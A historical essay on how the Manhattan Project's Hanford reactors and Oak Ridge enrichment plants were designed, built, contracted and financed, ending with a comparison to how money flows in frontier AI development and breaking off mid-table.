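DuPont's most famous precaution was to build each reactor with 2,004 fuel tubes, a third more than the 1,500 in an earlier design.

The reason is a ratio called k, the number of neutrons in one generation of a chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Water, aluminum and control rods absorb neutrons, which lowers k. By Babcock's account, k for the Hanford design was only about 2% above 1 before allowing for any of these.

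Babcock recalled that small design changes kept reducing this margin. The tubes contained slightly more aluminum than planned, for example, and engineers kept enlarging the holes for instruments and safety rods. Babcock and George Graves, Greenewalt's deputy, took the problem to DuPont's manufacturing managers one Saturday afternoon. The tubes had to pass through heavy shield blocks that were about to leave the factory, and crews at Hanford would not be able to drill more holes in them. The managers were only half convinced, but they agreed after learning that the change would delay the blocks by about a week.

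Wheeler, who had pressed Babcock to raise the matter, worried more specifically that one of the fission products, the lighter nuclei left after uranium splits, might absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction. Physicists use a unit called the barn to measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. The highest known value was about 50,000 barns, and Wheeler calculated that a fission product would have to exceed about 150,000 to cause serious trouble. He and Babcock went to Oak Ridge to look for signs of such a product in X-10, but the operators hadn't calibrated their instruments well enough to tell. Babcock let the matter drop to avoid making enemies, and more than 40 years later he still didn't know whether that had been the right decision.

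B Reactor first sustained a chain reaction on September 26, 1944. When the operators raised its power to 9 megawatts, the reaction faded and then stopped. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays within hours into xenon-135, and the xenon had built up until it absorbed too many neutrons for the reaction to continue. Babcock put xenon-135's neutron-absorption cross section at about 3.5 million barns, 70 times the previous record. Half of the xenon decays in about nine hours, so the reactor could later restart, but new xenon would then build up and stop it again.

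More fuel solved the problem, because a larger mass of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons and so has a higher k. On October 3 the operators ran the reactor at 10 to 15 megawatts with 1,003 tubes loaded, and by the end of November they had reached 124 megawatts. Workers then had to connect some 400 more tubes to the water supply. The reactor reached its full 250 megawatts on February 4, 1945, with 2,002 of the 2,004 tubes loaded.

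The margin was thus barely large enough. *Notes on Hanford reactor start-up*, a letter in Physics Today, points out that if xenon had shut the reactor down even with every tube full, the reactor would have been useless and the United States might have had to invade Japan. Babcock thought that with only 1,500 tubes the reactor would still have run, but at reduced power, making no more than about 100 grams of plutonium a day at first instead of the planned 250. Three reactors could make enough for a Nagasaki-type bomb in a little over eight days at the planned rate, but would have needed about three weeks at 100 grams a day each.

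The spare tubes worked because DuPont did not have to predict which fault would occur. They could make up for thicker aluminum or for an unknown fission product. Including them delayed the work by only about a week, whereas nobody could have added them once the reactor was running. But DuPont's margin of a third is not a rule for other projects, because precautions can also be wasted, as the water treatment equipment was.

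People who were there disagreed about who deserved credit for the margin. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, Roger Rohrbacher, who worked at Hanford, repeats a story that Fermi thought 1,500 tubes were enough and Greenewalt took the question to Groves. The Physics Today letter credits DuPont's Hood Worthington with following normal chemical engineering practice. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Norman Hilberry's Interview (1965)*, Hilberry, who was Compton's deputy, credits Wheeler's constant worry about fission products. These accounts can all be partly true, because DuPont was used to building in spare capacity and Wheeler gave it a reason from physics to do so here.

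The diagnosis also became a point of rivalry between scientists and engineers. Greenewalt remembered plotting the reactor's behavior on logarithmic paper that night, seeing a straight line and realizing that radioactive decay was responsible. He may have misremembered the details, since simple decay gives a straight line only when the time axis is linear. An Army officer's daily log from Hanford shows that the staff first considered six other explanations, including leaks of water and helium. On September 30 the officer recorded a theory that the reactor was poisoning itself, and by October 3 he was referring to xenon-135.

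Wheeler has the best claim to the diagnosis, and since he was a Chicago physicist working with DuPont's engineers, neither Chicago nor DuPont can take sole credit. He was at Hanford, suspected a fission product almost immediately and picked out three candidate pairs, each a substance and the one it decays into. Three small teams then calculated how each pair would behave. Babcock's team had the xenon, but by his own account it was so slow that Wheeler came over and finished the calculation. Fermi calculated that more fuel could overcome the effect. Near Chicago, the physicist Walter Zinn reproduced the effect in the small heavy water reactor that Groves had approved after the dispute with Wigner. Groves angrily asked why the earlier reactors hadn't revealed the problem, and Compton replied that changes in temperature had hidden it at Oak Ridge.

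### First plutonium

The staff applied what they had learned to the other two reactors. D Reactor started in December 1944 and F Reactor in February 1945, both slightly ahead of schedule, and F reached full power within a week. Emergency shutdowns also became rarer. B had 70 in its first four months, D had 21 and F had 8. A Japanese balloon carrying incendiary bombs caused one shutdown on March 10, when it hit a power line and cut off the electricity for two minutes.

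DuPont removed one of the first batches of slugs for chemical processing on January 18, 1945, almost four months after B Reactor started. Construction officially ended on March 31. Los Alamos had enough plutonium for a bomb by the end of May.

The reactors were already deteriorating. Neutrons made the graphite swell, which bent the fuel channels and threatened to jam the slugs. In August 1945 Worthington, who supervised the reactors, warned that the graphite conducted heat 30% less well than before and might crumble. He knew of no fix except rebuilding the reactors. DuPont kept them running, and General Electric inherited the problem when it took over Hanford in 1946.

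## How the uranium plants at Oak Ridge were built and run

The Manhattan District divided uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge among three plants and brought in a different set of companies for each, whereas DuPont did the whole job at Hanford.

| Plant | Method | Designer | Main builder | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | Magnets | Stone & Webster, with Ernest Lawrence's laboratory | Stone & Webster | Tennessee Eastman |
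| K-25 | Barriers | Kellex | J. A. Jones Construction | Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, part of Union Carbide |
| S-50 | Heat | H. K. Ferguson, copying a Navy design | H. K. Ferguson | A Ferguson subsidiary |

The committee that oversaw Groves decided in November 1942 to skip pilot plants for the magnetic and barrier methods, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010). The companies therefore discovered each process's problems in the full-scale plant, often while crews were still building it.

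### Y-12 and its magnets

The magnetic method came from the physicist Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. His separator, the calutron, was a vacuum tank between the poles of a large magnet. A source at one end produced a beam of uranium, and the magnet steered the uranium-235 into a separate collector. Each tank collected very little, so engineers arranged 96 tanks and their magnets in a 122-foot-long oval called a racetrack. Early plans assumed that 2,000 sources and collectors would separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing enough for one Hiroshima-type bomb would have taken more than a year.

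A review committee under Warren Lewis of MIT doubted in late 1942 that Lawrence could produce a militarily useful amount. James Conant, who worked closely with Bush, defended the method because the racetracks could start one by one, whereas the barrier plant would yield nothing until all of it was running. He thought the racetracks might produce enough for a bomb in 1944.

Stone & Webster, which had lost the plutonium job to DuPont, took over Y-12's design and construction, and Lawrence's laboratory supplied the experimental data. Groves persuaded Tennessee Eastman, a chemical company owned by Eastman Kodak, to run the plant. Westinghouse, General Electric, Allis-Chalmers and Chapman Valve made the equipment. On January 14, 1943, while the tank design was still changing, Groves stunned them all by demanding a working racetrack by July 1 and 500 tanks by the end of the year.

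Crews broke ground on February 18. At a meeting a month later, the contractors settled the design and added a second stage. Alpha racetracks would partly enrich natural uranium, and smaller Beta racetracks would finish enriching the Alpha product. Stone & Webster's crews were soon building faster than designers could draw blueprints. In July Oppenheimer warned that a bomb might need three times as much material as previously estimated, and Groves agreed to double the size of the plant.

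Recruiters interviewed an estimated 400,000 people for Stone & Webster's work building Y-12, according to the Manhattan District's history of the plant's construction (1947).

The first racetrack was ready for a trial at the start of November 1943, four months after Groves's deadline, and it hardly worked. Vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and operators made frequent mistakes. The magnets pulled the tanks out of line. Nobody had built magnets on that scale before. A veteran of the plant guessed, in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, that an Alpha magnet system weighed about 10,000 tons.

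The worst fault was in the magnet coils, which manufacturers had wound with silver borrowed from the Treasury because copper was scarce. When staff opened a few in early December, they found that rust and other sediment in the circulating cooling oil had caused short circuits, as the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)* recounts. Groves came to look on December 15 and sent the coils back to Allis-Chalmers. The engineers hoped the factory could clean them without taking them completely apart, but according to the Manhattan District, it had to rewind them. A pilot plant would probably have exposed the problem after damaging only a few coils.

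The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944 and did little better. By the end of February it had made about 200 grams of material that was 12% uranium-235, enough to provide samples and start the first Beta unit. The first four Alpha tracks did not all run together until April, four months late. The Beta building opened in March, but its beams separated the isotopes poorly and needed a complete redesign.

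### Training operators who did not know the purpose

Tennessee Eastman hired and trained almost 5,000 operating and maintenance workers while crews were still fitting out the first buildings. Lawrence's laboratory built prototype Alpha and Beta units for practice, and the company rushed to finish its own models at Oak Ridge. By the spring of 1945, Y-12 needed almost 22,000 people to keep running.

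Many of the operators were young women from East Tennessee high schools. Others had been clerks or waitresses, and the 75 cents an hour they earned was more than they had thought possible. The plant ran day and night on three shifts, and workers changed shifts every seven days. Each operator watched two control panels and adjusted them to keep the beams steady. She could learn to do this without knowing that the beams were uranium. Managers warned the men not to talk to the women who were at the panels.

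The District kept the purpose of the work secret by giving each worker only a small part of the job. Many learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Physicists had invented the calutron, but the company could fill thousands of jobs with people who had no scientific training, as long as it broke the work into routines and had maintenance crews on hand when a routine failed.

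According to the Department of Energy, about 12,000 people operated K-25, just over half as many as Y-12 needed. The most difficult work for K-25 was instead in the factories that made its parts.

### K-25 and the barrier

K-25 passed uranium hexafluoride gas through a long chain of stages called a cascade. At each stage, pumps pushed the gas into a tank containing a porous barrier. About half went through the barrier, slightly enriched in uranium-235, and moved up to the next stage. The other half went back to the stage below. Fresh gas entered about a tenth of the way up the cascade, enriched gas left at the top, and depleted gas left at the bottom.

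The original plan in December 1942 was for 4,600 stages producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day at 90% enrichment. This was nearly three times as many stages as a perfect barrier would have needed, because tests at Columbia University had shown that real stages separated the gas less well than theory predicted.

M. W. Kellogg, an engineering company, received the design contract that month. It set up a subsidiary, Kellex, to keep the project secret and its accounts separate, and put its own vice president of engineering, Percival Keith, in charge. Kellex grew to more than 3,700 employees and obtained major equipment from 96 contractors, according to the Manhattan District's history of K-25. Carbide and Carbon Chemicals signed on as operator in January 1943, more than two years before the plant produced anything, and helped choose the site.

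Ingersoll Rand gave up on the pumps, which had to run fast without leaking gas or letting in oil. Two other companies told Keith that nobody could make such a pump. Allis-Chalmers agreed to build a factory to make the pumps before anyone had settled the design. Nickel could withstand the corrosive gas, but making the plant's tanks out of solid nickel would have used up the national supply. Chrysler worked out how to plate them with nickel instead, and devoted a whole Detroit factory to the job.

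The barrier, a thin sheet of metal with billions of holes per square inch, was even harder to make. The holes had to be about as narrow as the distance a gas molecule travels between collisions. Gas would flow through wider holes as a mass, without separating the light molecules from the heavy ones. John Arnold, Kellex's research director, said in the Nuclear Museum's *John Arnold's Interview* that the barrier also had to stay porous while resisting a highly corrosive gas. Corrosion could clog the holes, and so could the solid that formed whenever the gas met moist air.

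By the end of 1941, researchers had a barrier that worked in the laboratory. The Smyth Report (Nuclear Weapon Archive, *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*) mentions one made by etching a thin sheet of silver-zinc alloy with hydrochloric acid. A single stage with such a barrier separated the isotopes, which proved the principle. But K-25 needed 7.5 million square feet of barrier, or about 172 acres. All of it had to have holes of the right size and survive being shaped, installed and exposed to the gas for months, and the laboratory test did not show that this was possible.

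Columbia's leading barrier candidate in 1943 was a nickel mesh devised by Edward Norris and Edward Adler. Houdaille-Hershey began building a factory in Decatur, Illinois, to produce it, but the mesh was brittle and its quality uneven. Kellex, Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Bakelite Corporation developed a rival barrier from nickel powder. In January 1944 Groves chose the powder barrier, and Houdaille-Hershey had to tear out machinery it had installed for the mesh. By then, crews had been working on K-25's main building since September 1943.

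Groves had decided what kind of barrier to make, but nobody could yet make it reliably. Columbia had turned the Nash Garage, a former car dealership on Broadway, into a pilot plant for barrier material, as the Nuclear Museum describes. At first only about 5% of the new barrier was usable, but by April around 45% was. For a time the only fallback was to produce so much that even a small usable fraction would be enough. In the Nuclear Museum's *Percival Keith’s Interview*, Keith gave much of the credit for finishing the plant to changing the barrier from flat sheets to tubes.

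Groves had meanwhile lowered K-25's enrichment target. In August 1943 he asked Kellex what plants enriching uranium to 5%, 15%, 36.6% and 90% would cost and when each could be ready, and he chose the 36.6% plant. (The Department of Energy puts the new target at around 50%, but the 36.6% figure comes from the Manhattan District's own records.) The lower target eliminated the top of the cascade, the most troublesome part, and left Y-12 to finish the enrichment. The completed cascade had 2,892 stages in a U-shaped row of connected four-story buildings, each arm half a mile long.

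The barrier was one of many parts that had to work together. The plant had 100 miles of process piping and half a million valves, and crews cleaned its equipment to standards the District compared to a surgery ward's. The designers grouped the stages into cells of six so that operators could shut down one cell for repair while the rest kept running. Secrecy also covered the plant's dangers. A military policeman told one worker to run if she ever noticed an unfamiliar odor, and said he could not tell her more.

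K-25 began production in March 1945. As late as the summer of 1944, its barrier still had problems and Y-12 was performing badly, so it was reasonable to doubt that Oak Ridge would supply a bomb during the war. Groves looked for another source of enriched uranium.

### S-50, the late addition

Groves found the heat method in the Navy, which Roosevelt had deliberately excluded from the bomb project. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing it for the Navy, whose main interest was in submarines. Bush and Conant had looked at Abelson's work in 1942 and decided that it would take too long to contribute much. Groves had not kept up with the Navy's research, but in April 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to him and suggested a second look. Oppenheimer argued that even slightly enriched uranium would help Y-12 while K-25 was in difficulty.

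Abelson was building a plant of 100 columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. Each column was a tall set of pipes, with liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot inner pipe and a cooled outer one, and the enriched liquid rose along the hot wall. The columns had no barriers or magnets, but they used enormous amounts of steam. K-25's nearly finished power station could supply steam before K-25 itself needed the electricity, so the District built S-50, its own plant of these columns, right behind the power station. S-50 also had a supplementary boiler house, shown in a photograph in Hewlett and Anderson's history, which the Department of Energy (2013) has put online.

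Groves gave H. K. Ferguson, a Cleveland engineering company, 90 days to bring 2,142 columns into operation. Ferguson saved most of the design work by copying Abelson's columns, but it had to make 21 times as many, and steam leaking from the joints held back production for months. That winter the finished racks of columns were already making small amounts of enriched uranium while the plant was still incomplete. Ferguson missed the deadline but finished by about March 1945, in time for the plant to help enrich uranium for the first uranium bomb.

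### Feeding one plant into the next

The District originally planned for K-25 and Y-12 each to make bomb-grade uranium on its own, rather than for the three plants to work as a production line. The Smyth Report's *Chapter XI. Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, available from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, describes the heat plant as a source of enriched feed for Y-12's magnets. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the District from Oak Ridge, worked out a schedule for moving partly enriched material between plants and kept revising it as each plant improved.

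In the final arrangement, uranium passed through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12. S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71% to about 0.89%, K-25 raised it to around 23%, and Y-12's Beta racetracks raised it to nearly 90%.

A calutron collects uranium-235 roughly in proportion to its share of the feed, because a beam can carry only so many atoms. Raising that share from 0.71% to 0.89%, as S-50 did, therefore gives about a quarter more uranium-235 from the same tanks, without more magnets or operators. Feed containing 7% would give about ten times as much as natural uranium. Each plant did the part of the enrichment it could do at the time, and Y-12 no longer had to start with natural uranium.

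Shipping records show that Oak Ridge had sent enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by mid-July 1945. From early March, when K-25 was just starting, to mid-July, it shipped about a quarter as much per day as it did over the rest of the year, so most of the benefit of running the plants together came after the war ended.

### The price of building before the design was final

Because construction had started so early, a design problem at Oak Ridge usually became a construction problem, often in more than one plant. When K-25's target fell in 1943, Y-12 had to do more of the enrichment. When the barrier trouble worsened in 1944, it became clear that K-25 would deliver only slightly enriched gas at first, so engineers had to redesign Alpha tanks to process it. Stone & Webster also began a new group of chemical buildings, one of them six stories high, to prepare the large quantities of K-25 material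 that the Alpha tracks would need. Then K-25 did better than expected. Its product was rich enough to go directly to the Beta tracks, so work on the chemical buildings stopped in June 1945.

The cost of this rework is hard to isolate because the project's totals do not separate it from the original work. Y-12 alone had more than 200 buildings and cost over $300 million to construct. The lost time is easier to identify, with four months lost on the first set of Alpha tracks and more on the Beta redesign.

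Waiting, however, would have delayed the plant. K-25 began production about 18 months after crews started on its main building. If Groves had delayed that start until he chose the barrier in January 1944, and the work had still taken 18 months, the plant would have opened four months later than it did, in July 1945, as the last of the Hiroshima bomb's uranium was reaching Los Alamos. Crews might have built faster with a settled design, so the early start may have saved less than four months. Still, K-25's output in spring 1945 went into the supply for the first bomb, and even a short delay would have reduced it.

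Building in batches also let the contractors use what they had learned. At Y-12, the later Alpha tracks were rectangular instead of oval, which made them much simpler to install. The first new building was ready eight months after crews started on it, although it was far larger than the original ones.

Starting early was still risky. Groves committed money to K-25 before anyone could make a usable barrier, its essential part, and without one the most expensive plant in the project would have been worthless. Y-12 worked but soon became obsolete. The District shut down its Alpha racetracks in September 1945, less than two years after the first trial, because K-25 could do their job more cheaply.

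## Contracts, ownership and wartime priorities

The companies that built and ran Y-12's Alpha racetracks lost no money when the racetracks closed. The government had paid for the racetracks and owned them, as it did nearly everything at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Groves's contractors were willing to start building from unfinished designs because their contracts left almost all the financial risk with the government. Few companies would have done so with their own capital at stake.

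### How a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract works

Most of these were cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which repay all the contractor's allowed costs and add a fee set in advance. Suppose the Army wants a plant that nobody has finished designing. The Army and a construction company agree on an estimated cost of $10 million and a fee of $400,000. The company hires workers, buys steel and sends the Army its bills. Government auditors check the bills, using manuals such as the War Department's *Administrative Audit Procedures for Cost-Plus-A-Fixed-Fee Supply Contracts* (1946), and can refuse to repay an expense that has nothing to do with the job. If the design then changes and the plant costs $15 million, the Army repays that amount, but the fee is still $400,000. The fee would be renegotiated only if the job itself changed, for example if the Army added a second plant.

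Compare what the company would earn under two other contracts, a fixed price of $10.4 million and a fee of 4% of whatever the plant costs:

| Contract | Profit if the plant costs $8 million | If it costs $10 million | If it costs $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $2.4 million | $0.4 million | Loss of $4.6 million |
| Cost plus fixed fee | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
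| Cost plus 4% | $0.32 million | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |

A company paid a fixed price keeps every dollar it saves, while one paid its costs plus a fixed fee keeps none, so it has less reason to bargain with suppliers or send surplus workers home. It still has some reason to finish, since managers stuck on a late job can't earn money elsewhere. A fee set as a percentage of costs is worse than either arrangement, because the company profits from waste. The Atomic Energy Commission (1951), which took over the Manhattan District's contracts, banned percentage fees in its purchasing rules.

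The Commission used fixed fees when it wanted construction to start before the design was complete, because contractors then had no basis for a firm bid. It told Congress that in such cases it was buying time as well as a plant. A fixed price would have failed for K-25. A bidder in early 1943 would have had to price millions of square feet of a barrier that nobody could make, and would have either refused or added an enormous margin for the risk.

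The government made up for the weak incentive by supervising contractors closely. A clause the Commission inherited from the District required the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, to approve all of a contractor's work. The officer could direct everything or leave the company a good deal of freedom. The Commission also barred contractors from charging it more for their own products than they charged other customers.

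These contracts became less necessary as the work became familiar. The District had mostly paid costs plus a fixed fee to the companies that processed raw uranium for its plants. By 1951 the Commission was paying them a set price per unit, usually renegotiated every quarter. At Oak Ridge, 19 of the 21 construction contracts then under way were for a lump sum.

### DuPont's terms

On December 21, 1942, DuPont signed a letter contract, a short agreement that lets work begin before the full contract is ready. In September 1943, shortly before the full contract, the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago agreed on a written account of what they were attempting. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943) reproduces it. By then, researchers had made about four millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the plant was supposed to make about a pound a day.

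Much of the memorandum lists ways the reactors could fail. The cooling water might corrode through the aluminum around the fuel. By-products might "poison" the reaction, as xenon did a year later. Losing as few as 15 badly placed tubes might put a whole reactor out of use, and radioactivity might make it impossible to repair. If the water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, the reactor could explode or burn, and the smoke could kill people until the wind had diluted it. DuPont offered its cost figures "as rough estimates only" and promised no result. Speed, assured production and safety took priority over cost.

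Before committing itself, DuPont had also asked the government to compare plutonium with the rival methods. The Lewis committee made that comparison in late 1942, and three of its five members were DuPont employees on loan.

Under the contract, the government repaid all of DuPont's costs, including a share of its head-office expenses, and covered any losses from the work. It agreed to "hold the Contractor harmless" if the plant injured people or damaged property. It also took possession of everything the plant made, which protected DuPont as much as the government, because this included dangerous waste that somebody had to store indefinitely. DuPont could leave nine months after the war ended. These terms were unusual enough that Groves had to persuade the comptroller general, the government's chief auditor, to accept them.

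The indemnity protected the companies decades later, when people who had lived downwind of Hanford sued DuPont and General Electric over releases of radioactive iodine. A federal appeals court rejected the companies' defense that they had been working for the government, but the government had to cover their costs under the old agreements.

Groves wrote in his memoirs, excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, that the contract included the one-dollar fee "for purely legal reasons". The government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender. Its auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full expected term.

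A normal fee would have been substantial, since even 1% of Hanford's plant cost was $3.4 million. DuPont turned it down largely because of the accusations that followed its sale of huge quantities of explosives to the Allies in the First World War. In 1934 a Senate committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota began investigating whether arms makers had helped draw the United States into that war for profit, and it called members of the du Pont family to testify. The accusation became known by the title of *Merchants of Death*, a popular book on the arms trade published the same year. The committee documented large profits but found little evidence of a conspiracy.

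DuPont's executives remembered this when Groves approached them eight years later. They kept a careful record of how they had joined the project step by step at the government's request, and after the war they sent Groves corrections to his draft history. Greenewalt, in an interview quoted by the Nuclear Museum, said that once the company had the president's assurance, taking the job became "a question of patriotic duty". That motive fits the fee, which meant giving up a profit of a few million dollars, but DuPont also avoided a liability that might have ruined it.

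### What the companies gained

The other operators took ordinary fees. Tennessee Eastman received $22,500 a month for running Y-12, plus $7,500 for each of the first seven racetracks and $4,000 for each additional one, so its fee grew with the size of the plant but not with the company's spending. With 15 racetracks the fee came to $107,000 a month, less than 2% of Y-12's average monthly operating cost between its first trial and the end of 1945. Carbide and Carbon Chemicals received $75,000 a month for K-25, and Ferguson's subsidiary received $11,000 a month for the much smaller S-50.

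Patents were the obvious way for the companies to profit beyond these small fees, but the government largely prevented this. According to the Manhattan District's history of the subject, federal policy was to control the project's inventions by patenting them. Wellerstein found that by the start of 1947 the project's patent officers had recorded 5,600 inventions and filed 1,250 secret applications. DuPont handed over all its patents and discoveries from Hanford. The government could not as easily take what employees had learned, but secrecy kept companies from selling products based on that knowledge, and the government was the only buyer of plutonium.

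DuPont's behavior after the war is good evidence that it saw little to gain from nuclear work. Wigner had accused the company of trying to monopolize the nuclear industry, but when Groves and the secretary of war begged it to stay at Hanford in 1946, its president, Walter Carpenter, refused. DuPont did return in 1950 to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb program on the Savannah River in South Carolina. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that it accepted the same terms as at Hanford, and that Greenewalt, by then the company's president, flatly said it had not wanted the job.

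General Electric is a better example of commercial advantage. It was interested in nuclear power, and when it agreed to replace DuPont at Hanford, the government also agreed to pay for a laboratory that the company would run in its home city of Schenectady, New York. General Electric later became one of the country's two main builders of nuclear power stations. How much this was due to Hanford is less clear, since its chief rival, Westinghouse, got its start by developing a submarine reactor for the Navy. Both companies could train engineers at public expense in a field closed to almost everyone else.

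Union Carbide also stayed on, and ran plants at Oak Ridge until 1984. A contract that pays a small fee can be good business if it lasts 40 years and puts almost none of the company's capital at risk. But the companies could not have counted on work lasting that long in 1943, when the project might have ended with the war.

### Why the government kept the plants

The government owned the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, and private firms ran them. The Army already used this arrangement, known as government-owned, contractor-operated, for munitions. Congress had begun paying for such plants in 1940, and at the wartime peak there were 77.

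Private ownership would have made little sense for fissile material. A company that owned Hanford would have had no customer but the government and a permanent store of radioactive waste. The government would have had to buy its bomb material from a supplier that could set the price. Government ownership also let the District close a plant or change its purpose without compensating an owner. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 wrote public ownership of the plants and their product into law.

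Because the government owned Hanford, it could change the operator without stopping the reactors. Groves considered Monsanto, which was running the laboratory at Oak Ridge, but thought it too small. He then pressed General Electric to take over, and its president, Charles Wilson, accepted in May 1946. Wilson wanted full repayment of costs and protection against liability, much as DuPont had. He also reserved the right to leave if the atomic energy law Congress was still debating imposed conditions the company disliked. DuPont withdrew by September 1. Many of the engineers and technicians stayed on under General Electric, and some who had seen B Reactor's xenon trouble still worked at Hanford 40 years later.

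The state owned the plant but had limited freedom to choose who ran it. To replace DuPont, it needed another large company that was willing to take over, and Groves had very few to choose from. General Electric, which replaced DuPont, stayed until 1968.

*Economy in Government Contracting* explains that Congress wanted the Commission to continue the District's practice of hiring companies and universities to do the work. The Commission's successor, the Department of Energy, still runs almost all of its national laboratories this way. When an operating contract ends, the department can hire a new operator while the buildings and most of the staff stay.

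### What only the government could supply

The companies brought engineers and managers, but in wartime they could not simply buy everything else they needed. The War Production Board, which controlled American industry, gave each military program a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill orders with higher ratings first. (The "DX" rating in the 2024 AGI proposal belongs to a later version of this system.)

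According to the Manhattan District's history of the priorities program (1947), the Manhattan Project received a priority rating of AA-3 in July 1942, the same as other war construction. The military chiefs had reserved the higher ratings for landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane gasoline. An ordinary rating also helped to hide the project's importance. The rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944, as the ratings of other construction projects rose too.

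The District's main advantage was the power, granted in September 1942, to assign AAA, the highest priority rating, to any single item it could not otherwise get in time. Other agencies had to justify each AAA rating in detail. Doing so would have revealed the District's secrets, so its Washington office could issue the ratings on its own authority and report them within 24 hours. Early in 1943, for example, the District needed $5 million worth of equipment from General Electric, but 80% of the company's orders already carried AA-1 ratings. The District's order, rated AA-3, would have waited behind them, so the District raised it to AAA.

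From October 1944 through February 1945, the District accounted for about $9 million of the $22 million in AAA ratings, more than the rest of the Army and more than the Navy and all other users combined. But it made most of its purchases on lower ratings. By March 1946 it had issued just over $77 million in AAA ratings, equal to about 4% of what the project had spent by the end of 1945.

A high priority rating moved the District's orders ahead of other buyers' but did not add manufacturing capacity, so the District also looked for used equipment. Early in 1944, Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools, and manufacturers were quoting delivery times of four to six months. The District's Washington staff heard that an aircraft factory on Long Island was losing its contracts. They stationed an officer there to keep other agencies from taking the tools, and kept Army trucks waiting until they could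 get permission to move the tools. Over the whole project, the District obtained about 4,000 used machine tools and 5,000 new ones.

Y-12's magnets used silver, which conducts electricity even better than copper, because the Army needed copper for shells. The Treasury lent the silver on condition that the War Department kept it under guard. The first estimate was 6,000 tons, but the total reached about 14,700 as the plant grew. A few other war plants had borrowed silver, but only in very small amounts. The Treasury got the last of Y-12's silver back in 1970.

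The government could also direct scarce workers to the project. In May 1944 the War Department and the War Manpower Commission declared that completing it took priority over any other activity in the country. The 90-day loans of electricians to Hanford and Oak Ridge depended on this kind of government backing, although the union's cooperation also mattered.

The government acquired land through eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for public use with compensation. At Hanford, it planned to buy about 220 square miles and lease another 400 around the reactors to keep people out. It announced in February 1943 that it would take nearly 3,000 tracts from about 2,000 owners. A private company would have had to bargain with each owner, and a single refusal could have left a family living inside the danger zone. DuPont's accounts don't include the residents' losses.

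### Electricity, and the one-seventh claim

Both sites drew on power systems that the federal government had built before or during the war. Hanford used the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams on the Columbia River, and Oak Ridge relied mainly on the Tennessee Valley Authority.

In August 1945, its peak month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, or about 0.9% of the 22,700 million that the United States generated in an average month between 1943 and 1945. Many accounts put the share at one-seventh, which is about 16 times too high. The physicist Cameron Reed checked that claim against official statistics in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. It comes from Colonel Nichols's 1987 autobiography and is repeated on a sign at Oak Ridge described in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

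Reed guesses that Nichols may have been thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority alone. Oak Ridge's power lines could deliver up to 310 megawatts, about one-eighth of the Authority's August 1945 capacity of 2,507 megawatts. This would explain how a man who knew the site so well made such a large mistake.

Even the smaller figure is a lot of power. Y-12 alone used about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours from November 1943 through July 1945, roughly 100 times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. But the project needed a large, steady block of power in one region, which government dams already provided, and it did not take over the national supply.

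The table sets out how the government and the companies divided the work and the risk at the main production plants.

| | Hanford | Oak Ridge's uranium plants |
|---|---|---|
| **Owned the plants and their product** | The government | The government |
| **Paid** | The government | The government |
| **Designed** | DuPont, from the Chicago laboratory's concept | Stone & Webster, Kellex and Ferguson, from university and Navy research |
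| **Built** | DuPont | Mainly Stone & Webster, J. A. Jones and Ferguson |
| **Operated** | DuPont, then General Electric from 1946 | Tennessee Eastman, Carbide and a Ferguson subsidiary |
| **Bore the risk of overruns and failure** | The government | The government, for allowed costs |
| **Bore the physical danger** | Workers and people living nearby | Workers and people living nearby |

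## Where the money goes in frontier AI

The government paid both to build the Manhattan Project's plants and to run them, so adding plant cost to operating cost gives the project's total. Frontier AI spending is harder to total because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their data centers from cloud companies. The developers' yearly expenses include this rent, while the cloud companies have capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. People call both AI spending, but adding them together counts the same chips twice, once when a cloud company buys them and again when a developer rents them.

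*The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Suppose a cloud company builds one and rents all of it to a developer for $10 billion a year. After five years, the cloud company has spent $42.5 billion and the developer has paid it $50 billion, which covers that spending and leaves a $7.5 billion margin. Adding the two companies' spending together would give $92.5 billion, but that counts the $42.5 billion cost of the data center twice.

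The timing also differs, because the cloud company pays most of its $38 billion before the developer pays any rent. Investment therefore far exceeds what developers spend while construction is growing fast.

Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both invest in Anthropic and supply it, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. The chip designer AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply the company with computing capacity worth more than $20 billion.

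### What a developer spends in a year

Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
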